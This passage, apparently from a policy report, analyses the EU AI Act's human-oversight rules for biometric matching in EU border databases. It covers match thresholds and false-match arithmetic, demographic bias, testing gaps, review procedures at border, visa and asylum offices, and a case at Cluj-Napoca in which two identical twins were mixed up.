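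Article 14 would seem to require her screen to show both images at a usable size, warn her when either is poor, and make the reject button as easy to reach as the confirm button. If the portal shows only "match" and hides the image quality, she can hardly interpret the output correctly. Data protection law addresses the same problem indirectly, through a later assessment of whether her review was meaningful. Under Article 14, a supervisor could find fault with the screen before it harms any traveller.

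*EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26 requires the authority, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The first three requirements resemble the regulators' token-gesture test. "Support" is the closest the Act comes to requiring enough time and colleagues, but an authority could easily read it more narrowly. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

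The Omnibus softened the separate duty on AI literacy in Article 4. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus did not change Articles 14 and 26. Once Article 26 applies, an authority that assigns an untrained guard to review matches therefore cannot use the softer wording of Article 4 as an excuse.

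Public authorities must also assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe their human oversight measures in that assessment. The Omnibus lets them refer to their data protection impact assessment instead of repeating its contents. This saves work, but a vague description of oversight in the data protection assessment can now serve for both.

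The Omnibus could also help oversight by allowing deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A border authority could use such data to test whether its officers confirm false face matches more often for some groups of travellers, but the law does not require this test.

### Two people for one identification

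Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, under which the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the text in *Human oversight*. "Action" arguably covers stopping someone in a station concourse as well as arresting them.

The rule covers only systems under point 1(a), although Vavoula describes it as applying to biometric identification in general. It does not cover the Canadian's fingerprint search or most searches at a border desk, because the traveller is present and takes part. It would apply to a camera that picks out people under SIS alerts as they walk past.

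A recital to the Act makes the rule easier to meet. The two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the operator of the system, so a border guard and a back-office examiner could satisfy the rule together. It can be enough for the system to log both checks automatically.

The two-reviewer rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A legislature has to make that judgment, not a shift supervisor. The Act sets no test for "disproportionate" and does not require a substitute safeguard, so one country could require two reviewers for a camera match while its neighbour requires one, even though both search the same database. The exception removes only the requirement for a second reviewer. The rest of Article 14 still applies, as do the data protection rules on automated decisions.

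Suppose an officer accepts 20% of the false matches she sees. If a second officer is equally good and judges independently, both will accept 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). If the second officer simply follows the first, the figure stays at 20%. The benefit of a second check therefore depends mostly on the officers judging "separately", as the rule requires. A second click on a screen that already shows a colleague's approval adds little.

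Requiring a second reviewer also increases missed matches. If each officer independently rejects 5% of genuine matches and both must confirm, nearly 10% of genuine matches will be missed (1 − 0.95²). At a border, some of those matches will concern wanted people. Defenders of the exception can also cite small crossings with one officer on duty at night, and cameras in crowds, where the person may be gone before a second reviewer answers.

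The argument about queues is weaker. The rule applies only when the system has identified someone and the authority wants to act on it, so the workload depends on the number of candidate matches, not the number of passengers. Brussels Airport handles roughly 875 passengers an hour when busy. If 2% of them (an invented figure) produced a candidate match, there would be about 18 cases an hour. At one minute each, these would take a second reviewer 18 minutes of every hour, which is a real burden but one a large airport could bear.

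The rule exists because a wrong match can have significant consequences, and this counts against the exception. The consequences are particularly serious in policing, asylum and border control, where a mistake can lead to detention or removal, so the exception covers the areas where people most need the rule. A legislature could answer the practical objections more narrowly by letting one officer approach a person and check a document, but requiring two officers before anyone is refused entry or detained. A blanket exemption for border control would be much harder to justify as proportionate.

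### Registration and guidance

Providers of high-risk systems, and the public authorities that use them, must register in an EU database. Article 49(4) puts systems for migration, asylum, border control and policing in a non-public section, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Vavoula points out that the entries do not have to include the training data or a summary of the fundamental rights assessment. She expects this to prolong the lack of transparency about AI in ETIAS and VIS.

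The same secrecy affects matching, since a public entry could have shown whether the sBMS uses machine learning for fingerprints. The restricted entry leaves out the description of a system's data and operating logic, so even an authority with access may not find the answer there. As worded, the list of who can read the entry does not include the EDPS, which would have to get the information directly from eu-LISA.

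A provider that uses Article 6(3) must also register and document its reasons. The Omnibus shortened the registration form, removing the short summary of those reasons and other items. This changes little for border systems, because their non-public entries never had to include the summary. The Omnibus confirms that national authorities can still request the full assessment. Outsiders might never learn of it if eu-LISA took the MID out of the high-risk class.

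The Commission must issue guidelines on the classification rules and on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The Omnibus requires them to cover Article 26 as well. For biometric matching, the most useful guidance would define active involvement and explain whether returning a candidate match can ever count as a preparatory task. Technical standards are meant to supply more detail, but they are behind schedule. At national level, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14.

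### The dates

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027. It did not change the special rule in Article 111(1) for the EU's large-scale databases. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, AI components of these databases that start operating before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), updated after the Omnibus, shows the same deadline.

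| High-risk system | When it starts | When it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| AI component of an EU large-scale database, such as the sBMS | Before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| AI component of an EU large-scale database | From 2 August to 1 December 2027 | Probably 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| National system for a public authority, such as an immigration service's own face search | Before 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
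| Any system under Annex III | From 2 December 2027 | From its first day |

The second row is an inference from Article 111. Paragraph 2 covers older high-risk systems "other than the systems referred to in paragraph 1", and a component that starts after 2 August 2027 falls outside paragraph 1.

If the MID starts in 2028 and counts as high-risk, it must comply at once, while the sBMS, which supplies its biometric comparisons, has until the end of 2030. An official would then work on a link in a system that must meet Article 14, using a match from one that does not yet have to. eu-LISA might also argue that the MID entered service earlier, because the interoperability regulations provide for the ETIAS Central Unit to use it on existing records during a transitional period before the official start.

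### The dispute over 2030

Tassinari criticises the exemption in Article 111 because of its consequences for the people whose identities the MID will link. Vavoula calls the delay peculiar. The sBMS has been in use since May 2025 and may run for more than five and a half years before Article 14 applies to it. In that time, border guards will use it on millions of travellers who mostly cannot vote in the EU and may have left before they learn of an error.

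Older high-risk systems in private hands do not have to comply with the Act unless their design changes significantly. The recitals describe the fixed deadlines for public authorities and the EU databases as a stricter exception to that rule, made for public accountability. The Commission's 2021 proposal was weaker, and Vavoula reads it as having excluded the databases from the outset. Compared with that proposal, the 2030 deadline was a gain for people whose data is in the databases.

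Neither account explains why the EU databases needed five months longer than national public systems. The Omnibus justifies only its general delay, citing late standards, delays in setting up national authorities, and the cost of complying without them. The databases may have been given the extra time partly because replacing a matching engine during the EES rollout would have added to the trouble at the borders. That could justify postponing a software redesign, but not officer training under Article 26, which requires no software changes.

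The Omnibus has also made the exemption less unusual. Under the original dates, a national system that started in September 2026 would have had to comply immediately, while a new EU component would have had more than four years. Now both have until 2030. The main remaining advantage for EU systems is that a significant design change ends the grace period for a national system, but Article 111(1) contains no such trigger. eu-LISA could arguably install a new face-matching model in 2028 and still not have to comply until the end of 2030.

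The prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act already apply to the databases. Evaluators must also take the Act's requirements into account in each periodic evaluation of the databases, as must legislators whenever they replace or amend the laws behind them. An evaluator could therefore assess the officer's screen against Article 14 well before 2030, although eu-LISA would not yet have a legal duty to fix any problems the evaluator found.

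## Setting the match threshold and counting the false matches to expect

The officer who checks a match sees only the candidates whose similarity scores reached the threshold. Two scans of the same finger usually score higher than scans from two different people, but the ranges overlap because a smudge can lower the score of a genuine match and two strangers' prints can be similar enough to score high. Any threshold in that overlap will produce some false matches and miss some genuine ones.

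If eu-LISA lowered the match threshold to miss fewer people, border guards would immediately have more cases to review, even with the same number of travellers and staff. An airport can open another desk, but it can't change how many false candidates the central service sends.

False matches and missed matches harm different people. In a 1:N search, a false match makes officials suspect a traveller of being someone else, while a missed match lets a person with an entry ban register again under a new name. In a 1:1 check, a missed match stops an honest traveller at the kiosk, and a false match lets in someone using another person's passport.

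### The values in the law

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* sets accuracy values for the EES. For 1:1 checks, it uses the false match rate (the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts) and the false non-match rate (the share of comparisons between a person and their own record that the software wrongly rejects). For 1:N searches, it uses the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the false negative identification rate (FNIR).

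| Check | Data | False matches set at | Missed matches must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 verification | Fingerprints | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1:1 verification | Face | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1:N identification | Fingerprints | 0.1% (FPIR) | 1.5% (FNIR) |
| 1:N identification | Fingerprints and face together | 0.1% (FPIR) | 1% (FNIR) |

These values are for testing the software at one setting. When the threshold is set so that 0.1% of searches for people outside the database return a false match, the software must miss fewer than 1.5% of the people who are in it. eu-LISA does not have to use that setting for every search. The decision allows several search configurations for border and immigration purposes. At least one must meet the performance requirements in a separate Commission decision, and others may be stricter or less strict. Two searches of the same database could therefore have quite different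 error rates.

A 1:N search needs a far higher threshold than a 1:1 check, even though the false match rates allowed for the two are similar. Suppose a database holds N people and each comparison has an independent probability f of a false match. The FPIR, the probability of at least one false match in a search, is then 1 − (1 − f)^N, or roughly N × f when that product is small. With an assumed 100 million people, keeping the FPIR at 0.1% requires f to be about one in 100 billion. At the 0.05% allowed for 1:1 checks, an average search would return 50,000 wrong people. The sBMS stored 400 million templates when it started, according to Biometric Update's *EU launches interoperable biometric matching service for border control*, although one person can have several templates. If the number of people in the EES doubles and the threshold stays the same, the FPIR roughly doubles.

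In 1:1 checks, missed matches are the more visible error. If the software checked the faces of all 875 or so passengers who reach Brussels Airport in a busy hour and missed 1% of them, about nine honest travellers an hour would need an officer. The false match rate of 0.05% probably understates the share of real impostors the software will accept by face, because eu-LISA measures it by comparing a traveller with records picked at random from the database. Many of those records belong to people of another sex, age or region, whereas someone who borrows a passport will choose one from a person who looks like them.

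The decision sets no value for 1:N searches by face alone, which only law enforcement may run. Such a search can return up to 400 candidates. The user receives the best 200 first, and the rest after confirming that the first batch did not lead to a match. If a detective receives a full batch of 200 and the person she wants has one record, at least 199 of the candidates are wrong. The software only produces a shortlist, so she must do nearly all the identification herself.

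### Two meanings of a false positive rate

The decision gives two incompatible accounts of the FPIR. Its definition, taken from the EES Regulation, is "the proportion of returned matches during a biometric search" that belong to someone other than the traveller. On that definition, at a rate of 0.1%, only one in 1,000 returned matches would be wrong, and a reviewer would have almost no errors to catch.

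The 0.1% makes sense only as the share of searches that return a false match, which is how engineers normally use the term. It cannot be the share of returned matches that are false, as the definition says, because eu-LISA measures it by comparing a traveller's biometrics with every record except her own. Every match returned in such a search is false, so the share would always be 100%. An official who took the definition literally would expect nearly every match to be correct and would have less reason to check.

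### 100,000 searches

Suppose that officers use fingerprints to search the EES for 100,000 people who appear to be new to it, and that 50 of them already have a record under another identity. The figure of 50 is an assumption. According to eu-LISA, its quarterly EES statistics cover refusals of entry, revoked and extended stays, and exemptions from fingerprinting, so they do not include the real number.

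If the software performs exactly at the legal values, it finds 98.5% of the 50, or about 49, and misses one. It also produces a candidate for 0.1% of the other 99,950 people, or about 100. The officers therefore receive about 149 candidates, of which about two-thirds are false matches.

The software made a false match in only one search per thousand, but people with a second identity were rarer still. With p for the share of people who already have a record, the general formula is:

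share of candidates that are wrong = (1 − p) × FPIR ÷ [(1 − p) × FPIR + p × (1 − FNIR)]

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody at the matching service controls.

| People per 100,000 who already have a record (assumed) | True candidates | False candidates | Share of candidates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 95% |
| 50 | 49 | 100 | 67% |
| 500 | about 493 | about 100 | 17% |
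| 5,000 | 4,925 | 95 | 2% |

True and false candidates are equally common at about 100 people per 100,000, where p is close to the FPIR. Tourists on a first visit are probably well below that. Asylum applicants searched in Eurodac are likely to be far above it, because many will have given fingerprints in another member state. The calculation is the same for Eurodac, although the EES values do not apply there. An airport officer may find that most candidates are wrong, while an asylum official using equally good software may go weeks without seeing a false one, which will make it harder to stay alert.

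The threshold affects both the reviewers' workload and the number of people missed, as a comparison of three settings shows, again assuming 50 people with a second identity and two minutes per candidate. The legal values give five hours' work and one missed person. The error rates for the other two settings are invented, but a stricter threshold does lower the FPIR and raise the FNIR, and a looser one does the opposite. A stricter setting with an FPIR of 0.01% and an FNIR of 4% gives 10 false candidates and 48 true ones, which take just under two hours to review, and misses two people. A looser setting with an FPIR of 1% and an FNIR of 0.5% gives about 1,000 false candidates and 50 true ones, which take 35 hours. That is 30 hours more than under the legal values, to find less than one additional person. If the reviewers don't have those hours, they will spend less time on each candidate and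 may miss the extra person anyway.

Searching several databases at once increases the number of false matches to review. Three databases, each with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%, would together give a false candidate in about 0.3% of searches for people who are in none of them.

An officer who could see the matching scores could look harder at candidates that only just reached the threshold, but it isn't clear who gets to see the scores. When the EDPS (2026) examined Europol's planned searches of the EES, it asked Europol to clarify whether biometric matches from eu-LISA will come with a matching score and, if so, how the score will be used. This was late to be asking, since the EES had already started.

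### 87,000 fingerprint checks a day

The European Commission's *2026 State of Schengen Report* (2026) gives the best public indication of how many fingerprint checks are run. Since the EES started, the daily total for all member states in SIS and its fingerprint search system, AFIS, has risen from about 17,000 to about 87,000. Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction* describes these as checks "against EU databases", which is broader than the Commission's wording.

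If all those checks were 1:N searches for people not in SIS, an FPIR of 0.1% would produce about 87 false candidates a day. That is an average of three a day in each of 29 countries, which reviewers could easily manage even if false candidates made up a high share of all candidates.

Several of these assumptions may be wrong, however. The 0.1% value is for the EES, not SIS. The matching software may also differ, because SIS has an older search system, AFIS, while the sBMS started in May 2025 for VIS and the EES, according to eu-LISA. The Commission does not say how many checks returned a candidate or how many candidates officers rejected. Without those two figures, the 87,000 figure is not evidence that the matches were right or that anyone had time to check them.

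The same report gives a rough indication of how rare serious cases are. By 20 April 2026, the EES had recorded more than 60 million entries and exits, and border guards had refused entry to nearly 800 people as threats to internal security, or about 1.3 per 100,000 crossings. Most of these refusals may have had nothing to do with biometrics, and the figure leaves out anyone the guards missed. But if people enrolled under another identity are roughly as rare, the top row of the prevalence table is more realistic than the main example, and about 19 in 20 candidate matches would be false.

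### Who gets more false matches

An average of 0.1% can hide large differences between demographic groups. Most of what is known about these differences comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US body whose tests are the international benchmark, according to eu-LISA's *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, a policy brief from March 2026. NIST's 2019 study of 189 face recognition algorithms found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred. In good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and generally higher for women than for men. Children and older people also had more false matches than adults in between. Missed match rates varied less, often by a factor of less than three.

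The differences are not inevitable. Some of the most accurate search algorithms in the study showed no measurable gap in false matches, and several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is part of the cause. The study is seven years old, and face recognition has improved a lot since then. It is a good guide to which groups eu-LISA should test separately, but it can't show how well the sBMS performs on them.

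A system can meet the legal limit on its false match rate even if most of the false matches fall on a small group of travellers. Suppose one group makes up 10% of the people searched and has a false match rate ten times that of everyone else. The overall rate could still be 0.1%, which would produce 100 false candidates in 100,000 searches. About 53 of them would come from that group.

Fingerprints reduce this problem in border searches, which use four fingers, with or without the face. Face differences matter more in police searches and at kiosks that verify travellers by face alone. Identical twins are the extreme case, because most face software cannot tell them apart, although their fingerprints differ. Some people's fingerprints are harder to match, however. Young children have small, soft ridges that change size as they grow. Older people often have dry skin and flattened ridges, and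 years of manual work can also wear ridges down.

The EES takes no fingerprints from children under 12, and Decision 2019/329 does not allow face-only searches for border purposes. A border guard therefore cannot use a 1:N search to discover that a nine-year-old is already in the EES under another name, and can only compare the child's face with the record that the accompanying adult presents. The ban on face-only searches spares children the many false matches that such searches would produce, but it also makes the system of little help in spotting a trafficked child with a new identity.

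### Poor images

Poor capture affects people of every group, and the rules for handling it change where the resulting errors occur. If the first fingerprints are too poor, border staff should try twice more. If the prints are still poor, the EES stores them and flags them so that staff can take better ones at the next crossing. Officers can still verify the traveller against the poor prints, but border searches skip them. Police searches may include them, and if a poor print produces a match, the system must notify the police that they need additional checks to confirm it.

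Leaving poor prints out of border searches avoids many doubtful candidates. But a border search then cannot find a person using a new name if their only stored prints are poor, and a monthly error rate that covers only searchable prints would not count this as a missed match. People who want to avoid recognition therefore have a reason to give bad prints. VIS, by contrast, searches all its templates, according to eu-LISA's *Interoperability of the EU large scale IT Systems* (2022), a conference presentation. An officer who works with both systems would need to know that when a traveller's fingers are worn, the lack of a match in the EES is weaker evidence that the traveller is not already registered.

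For faces, the same presentation describes software that looks for faults staff can correct, such as sunglasses, an open mouth, bad lighting or a head turned to one side. The software also uses AI to compute a quality score from 0 to 100, which predicts whether the image will match. The service's quality check therefore probably involves machine learning, whether or not its fingerprint matching does. In 2022 eu-LISA still had to fine-tune the quality threshold, which it planned to do after accuracy work ahead of the EES launch. It had already relaxed some factors to suit conditions at the border. An image below the threshold triggers a warning but is not rejected. This is sensible at a crowded airport because it avoids turning travellers away over bad lighting, but it makes the job harder for whoever later has to compare the picture with a face.

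Some travellers give no fingerprints. eu-LISA reported that the EES recorded 492,345 exemptions from fingerprinting from 12 October to the end of December 2025. The figure will probably grow, because countries could run the system without biometrics for the first 60 days, according to eu-LISA's full statistics. The Commission's Schengen report also mentions that some countries had trouble registering complete biometric data.

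### What eu-LISA measures and what it publishes

Under Decision 2019/329, eu-LISA must measure the accuracy of the EES at least once a month. It uses samples of real data from each member state, taken at chosen border crossing points. The measurement is automatic, the operator sees no personal data, and the system deletes the templates afterwards.

To measure the FNIR, eu-LISA searches for people whose own records are in the database and counts how often the search fails to find them. The process begins with an ordinary 1:1 verification of each traveller, and the decision does not specify what happens to those who fail it. If the sample excludes them, it will exclude many people with worn fingerprints or old photographs, and the measured FNIR will be too low. A failed verification may mean that the traveller is an impostor or that the software made a mistake. The rate of missed 1:1 matches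 therefore counts a failure only when someone has confirmed the traveller's identity by other means, so it depends partly on officers identifying people correctly.

The decision does not require eu-LISA to publish the monthly results or break them down by age, sex or nationality. It also sets no consequence for missing a target.

On 26 August 2021, the Commission adopted two decisions on performance requirements and monitoring for the sBMS, C(2021) 6159 and C(2021) 6169, one under each interoperability regulation. When it set the start date in 2025, it cited both by their internal document numbers, without the Official Journal reference it gave for other laws. The error rate the EU considers acceptable for the whole service is hard to find, whereas the EES values are public.

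The most substantial test of the service took place before the EES started, when eu-LISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science department, evaluated the sBMS on close to 500,000 real records from VIS, with the approval of the EDPS. They set out to measure all four error rates in the EES values, according to *Protection of Your Personal Data*, eu-LISA's privacy notice for the people whose records were used. The data included age, gender and nationality, which was enough to compare groups. Neither the notice nor the policy brief gives any results.

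Even good test results might not hold at the border. Visa applicants do not represent Canadians, Britons or others who travel without a visa, and a consulate can take more care over fingerprints than a border guard with a queue. Also, if the test searched against 500,000 people or fewer, the same threshold would produce about 200 times as many false matches, or more, in a database of 100 million. The testers may well have corrected for this, but outsiders cannot check.

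### Who could test the software independently

eu-LISA concedes in its policy brief that the EU has no independent testing capacity comparable to NIST's. Public authorities rely mainly on the American results, which follow the needs of American agencies and might not always remain public. Germany, France and the Netherlands have institutes that do some testing, but generally do not publish it. EU-funded research projects have run evaluations and then ended. For bias in particular, the brief warns that authorities and civil society would have no way to verify for themselves how a technology performs.

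Vendors' own tests are a poor substitute, because vendors seldom disclose their data or methods and the results are hard to compare. Artificial faces and fingerprints would avoid the privacy problem, but they do not yet represent real travellers well enough to measure accuracy. The EDPS generally opposes using live data for tests without a clear legal basis, but in 2022 it accepted that neither synthetic data nor vendors' figures would give enough reassurance about bias in the sBMS, and it recommended using a representative sample of real records.

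The brief proposes a common store of biometric data for testing, followed by a central platform on which vendors submit algorithms for automated evaluation. It considers three sources for the data: the EU databases, national databases, and volunteers at the border. Collecting data from volunteers would be slow and would lengthen the queues, and national laws may prevent countries from sharing their records. The EU databases are therefore the most practical option, but the brief finds a clear legal basis for such testing only for the sBMS in connection with the EES, not for VIS or SIS. Using visa applicants' fingerprints to rank commercial products also differs from the purpose for which the applicants gave them. A legislature should decide whether that use is acceptable, rather than the agency that holds the data.

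At first, the platform would run only technology evaluations, which test an algorithm on stored images. These could show that a matcher confuses older women more often than young men, but not that the cameras at one airport face a bright window or that officers confirm whatever appears on their screens. The brief leaves tests in realistic or live settings for a later stage.

The brief mainly treats independence as independence from vendors. eu-LISA led the drafting, with two Commission departments, Europol and Frontex. The brief recommends that a "trusted authority", which it doesn't name, run the data store and the platform. eu-LISA would be an obvious candidate because it already holds the records in a secure data centre, but it would then be testing a service that it bought, runs and has declared ready for use. A legal act on EUR-Lex gives eu-LISA a similar double role in data quality,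 both implementing the automated checks and assessing them.

Moving the records to an outside laboratory would create a second store of very sensitive data, which is a serious objection, but the tester does not need to hold the data. An earlier EU research project, BEAT, built a platform on which the host kept the data and outsiders submitted algorithms without seeing it. eu-LISA could keep the records in the same way, while a separate body chose the samples, set the tests and published the error rates for each group.

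## Checking a fingerprint or face match at the border, the visa desk and the asylum office

Even a well-tested matcher returns some false candidates, which an official has to separate from the true ones. The rules for doing so differ a lot between the databases. Asylum offices can call on trained experts and don't have to decide while someone waits at a desk, whereas border guards work from a passport and a screen while travellers queue.

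### At the border desk

Chapter II of Regulation (EU) 2017/2226, which created the EES, sets out the order of checks. The guard starts with the passport, using the search portal to look for a file that matches the traveller's names, date of birth, nationality and sex, and the passport's type, number, issuing country and expiry date. If there is one, she makes a 1:1 comparison using the traveller's live face or fingerprints. If that check fails, she must try the other biometric. A visa holder's fingerprints are stored in VIS, not the EES, so she checks them against VIS.

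The border guard can run a 1:N search if the passport search finds no file, if the 1:1 check fails, or if she doubts who the traveller is. That search uses fingerprints, alone or together with the face. If it finds nothing on a traveller who needs no visa, she must also consult VIS, since he may once have applied for a visa under another name or nationality.

A returning traveller therefore counts as identified when his passport leads to a file and one biometric matches it. The guard checks a second biometric only if the first fails or she has doubts. This keeps the check short, and for most people it is enough. But a face match on the screen is likely to remove any doubts she had, and the procedure then ends. At many smaller airports without automated gates, according to Emerging Europe's *Border line*, an officer checks one biometric and updates the file by hand, so the new record depends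 on a single comparison.

The stored photograph should at least be usable. Border staff must take it live. They may copy the picture from the passport chip only in exceptional cases, after an electronic check that it matches the traveller's face. Each country must report to the Commission every year on how often it does this and why.

A kiosk can run the same 1:1 check without an officer. Under the Schengen Borders Code, as EU Monitor reproduces it, the guard supervising the crossing may still refer a kiosk user to a colleague at her own discretion. If the traveller then goes through an e-gate in a different place, the gate has to verify his identity again.

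Chapter II of the EES Regulation doesn't give guidance on how to compare two images, set a minimum time for the comparison or require a second opinion. Elsewhere, the Regulation requires staff to be trained in data security, data protection and fundamental rights before they use the system. This training won't teach a guard to tell two similar faces apart, though it should teach her to handle the data lawfully.

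### At the asylum office

Eurodac has the strictest checking rules of the four systems. A match there can determine which country has to handle an asylum claim. The new Eurodac law, Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024), has an article on facial images in addition to the general one on comparing biometric data. Face-only comparison is mainly for people whose fingerprints are unavailable, for example because their fingertips are too damaged.

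When Eurodac returns a fingerprint match, a fingerprint expert in the country that ran the search must check it immediately "where necessary". National rules define who counts as an expert, but the person must have specific training in the kinds of comparison that Eurodac involves. This duty is weaker than the one in the previous regulation, from 2013, which required an expert to check every result. The new regulation leaves countries to decide when a check is necessary, so a country with a backlog could decide that a high-quality match rarely needs one.

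If the fingerprints and the face both match, the country can choose whether to check the face result. If only the face matches, someone trained in line with national practice must check and verify it at once. This is sensible because the strictest duty applies where the evidence is weakest. The training requirement is looser, however, because "national practice" could mean training as a forensic examiner in one country and a short course in another.

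The country that ran the search then makes the final identification, in cooperation with any other country concerned. If the match turns out to be false, it must erase the result and tell eu-LISA within three working days. Chapter II of the EES Regulation contains no equivalent duty. eu-LISA should therefore learn about false matches that asylum offices catch, but when a border guard catches one, there may be no record of it outside that guard's country.

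### At the visa desk and with a SIS alert

A consulate has more time than a border post. Under the EU Visa Code, it normally has 15 days to decide on an application, and up to 45 in difficult cases. Staff search VIS for earlier applications by the same person, and can also search the EES by fingerprint. The officer who decides has good images to compare but may never meet the applicant, because many countries pay outside companies to collect the forms and fingerprints. If a match appears under a second name, the officer may therefore be unable to ask the applicant about it in person.

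A 2021 amendment to the VIS Regulation adds automatic searches of other databases, whose results the visa authority verifies by hand. The authority compares the identity in the application with the record the search found, and erases the hit if they do not match. As with the EES, staff need training in data protection and security but no qualification in comparing fingerprints or faces.

SIS searches usually start from a name or a passport number. If the search finds an alert, the officer uses the photographs and fingerprints in it to confirm that the traveller is the person the alert concerns. She may also search SIS by fingerprint at any time, and must do so if she can't establish someone's identity in another way. If she has doubts, she can ask for the background to an alert from her country's SIRENE bureau, one of the national offices that exchange information about alerts. A bureau normally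 has to answer another bureau's request within 12 hours, which is fast for an international inquiry but could make a passenger miss a connecting flight.

| Match | Who checks it | Required training | Compared with | Time allowed | Second person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EES, at the border | Border guard; a kiosk or gate can run the 1:1 check | Data security, data protection, fundamental rights | Passport data, then stored face or fingerprints, then all searchable fingerprints | No deadline, but the traveller is waiting | No |
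| Eurodac, fingerprints | Fingerprint expert, where necessary | Specific training in Eurodac comparisons | The stored fingerprints | Immediate check; three working days to report a false match | No second examiner, but cooperation with other countries concerned |
| Eurodac, face only | Trained expert | Set by national practice | The stored facial image | Same as for fingerprints | Same as for fingerprints |
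| Visa application | Visa officer | Data security and data protection | VIS files and records in other databases | Usually 15 days for the whole decision | No |
| SIS alert | The officer who finds it | Data security, fundamental rights, SIS procedures | Photographs and fingerprints in the alert | No deadline; up to 12 hours for a SIRENE reply | No, though the officer can ask SIRENE |

These rules don't reflect how quickly a mistake can cause harm. An asylum seeker usually has weeks before a transfer, during which someone might discover the mistake. But a traveller can be on a plane home the same evening because one guard with no training in comparing faces mistook them for someone under an entry ban.

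A wrongful refusal can also affect the traveller's next trip. Guards must record each refusal in the EES, where border authorities in other countries can see it, as The Brussels Times' *EU rolls out biometric border system, detecting identity fraud, security risks* (2026) explains. If the reason was a SIS alert that already contains biometrics, and the traveller has none in the EES, the guard does not add any. After a false match, the EES would therefore hold an innocent person's name and passport number with the refusal, but no fingerprints or facial image to show that he isn't the person in the alert. The next guard would have to check the alert itself to find out.

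### The twins at Cluj-Napoca

In late May 2026 a British woman tried to fly home from Cluj-Napoca in Romania. The border police told her that she appeared to have overstayed, because the EES showed a trip to Amsterdam in April with no exit. Her identical twin, not she, had made that trip. Jon Stone of Politico, where the woman works, reported her story without naming her, and Adevărul's *Sistemul de scanare facială a dat greș în România* relays his article in detail.

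When the woman mentioned her sister, the officers first accused her of lending out her passport, according to Newsbomb's *EES*. The sister was in Britain at the time and had never been to Romania. After about 15 minutes, the police let the woman board.

Politico suggested that the EES mixed up the sisters because of their faces, and possibly because they share a surname, date of birth and nationality. They have different first names, fingerprints and passports.

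Politico asked Vavoula what might have happened, and she suggested two separate errors. In Amsterdam, the exit check may have gone wrong on 12 April, two days after the EES became fully operational, because the system at that checkpoint was not ready or was malfunctioning. In Cluj, the officers seemed to have relied on the face alone. She called this anchoring bias, which means fixing on the first piece of evidence and ignoring the rest. Vavoula was working from Politico's description, not the EES records, so her account of Amsterdam is an informed guess. Her criticism of the Cluj check has better support because the Romanian Border Police later conceded much of it.

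After the article came out, the police said an internal review had found that the EES had worked correctly, that staff had not followed the applicable procedures and that the incident was isolated. They also said that they had corrected the data and given the employees extra training, according to Romania Insider's *EU’s Entry-Exit border control system mistakenly identifies two identical twin sisters*. The police may have meant that the software processed a bad record as its designers intended, which would explain why the data still needed correcting. If so, their account is compatible with Vavoula's, but it leaves open who made the bad record.

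The missing exit record could not have made the woman an overstayer unless the file showed other long stays. British visitors may spend 90 days in any 180-day period in the Schengen area. If she had entered around 12 April and never left, she would have been there for about 50 days by the end of May. The officers may have taken an open record as proof of an illegal stay without counting the days.

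Since most face software can't tell identical twins apart, a face check could not have caught the error. An officer comparing the photographs by eye would probably have fared no better. Several other checks could have worked:

- In Amsterdam, a properly recorded exit would have closed the sister's file in April. The Romanian officers would then have had no open stay to ask about, even if they had opened the wrong file.
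- When the woman entered the Schengen area in May, a search on her full passport data should have led to her own file, or to none. If the sister's trip was already attached to her file, the guard could have noticed a visitor arriving who had apparently never left.
- In Cluj, the officers could have compared the first name and passport number behind the Amsterdam entry with the passport in their hands. This takes seconds and is the first step in the legal order of checks.
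- Once she had mentioned a twin, they had a clear reason to doubt the match. A 1:1 fingerprint check against the Amsterdam record would have separated the sisters, provided that the Dutch authorities had taken the twin's fingerprints.

The suspicion that the woman had lent her passport was plausible, because her twin could have passed for her. But the officers could also have tested this by checking whether the passport number on the Amsterdam entry was the woman's. If it was her sister's, no passport had been lent.

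Vavoula reportedly holds that guards must check the face against the fingerprints or the passport. This is plainly right about the passport, but the officers had to check fingerprints only if they had a doubt, because Chapter II otherwise accepts a successful face check on its own. A rule requiring fingerprints whenever a match contradicts the traveller's account would have made that check mandatory at Cluj even without a doubt, and it would affect few other passengers.

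### Was it isolated?

The case took a pair of twins, a faulty record and a careless check. None of these is very unusual, though the police had reason to call the case isolated because it needed all three. By common estimates, about 4 in 1,000 births produce identical twins, so roughly 8 in 1,000 people have an identical twin. Spain counted 19.1 million British visitors in 2025, according to Emerging Europe. At that rate, about 150,000 of those visits would have been by an identical twin.

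Faulty records are common enough that the Dutch border force, the Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, has a web page about them. *Incorrect or missing registration in the Entry/Exit System (EES)* lists duplicate files, missing entries or exits, and data that differ from a traveller's real movements, and warns that these can cause problems at automated gates.

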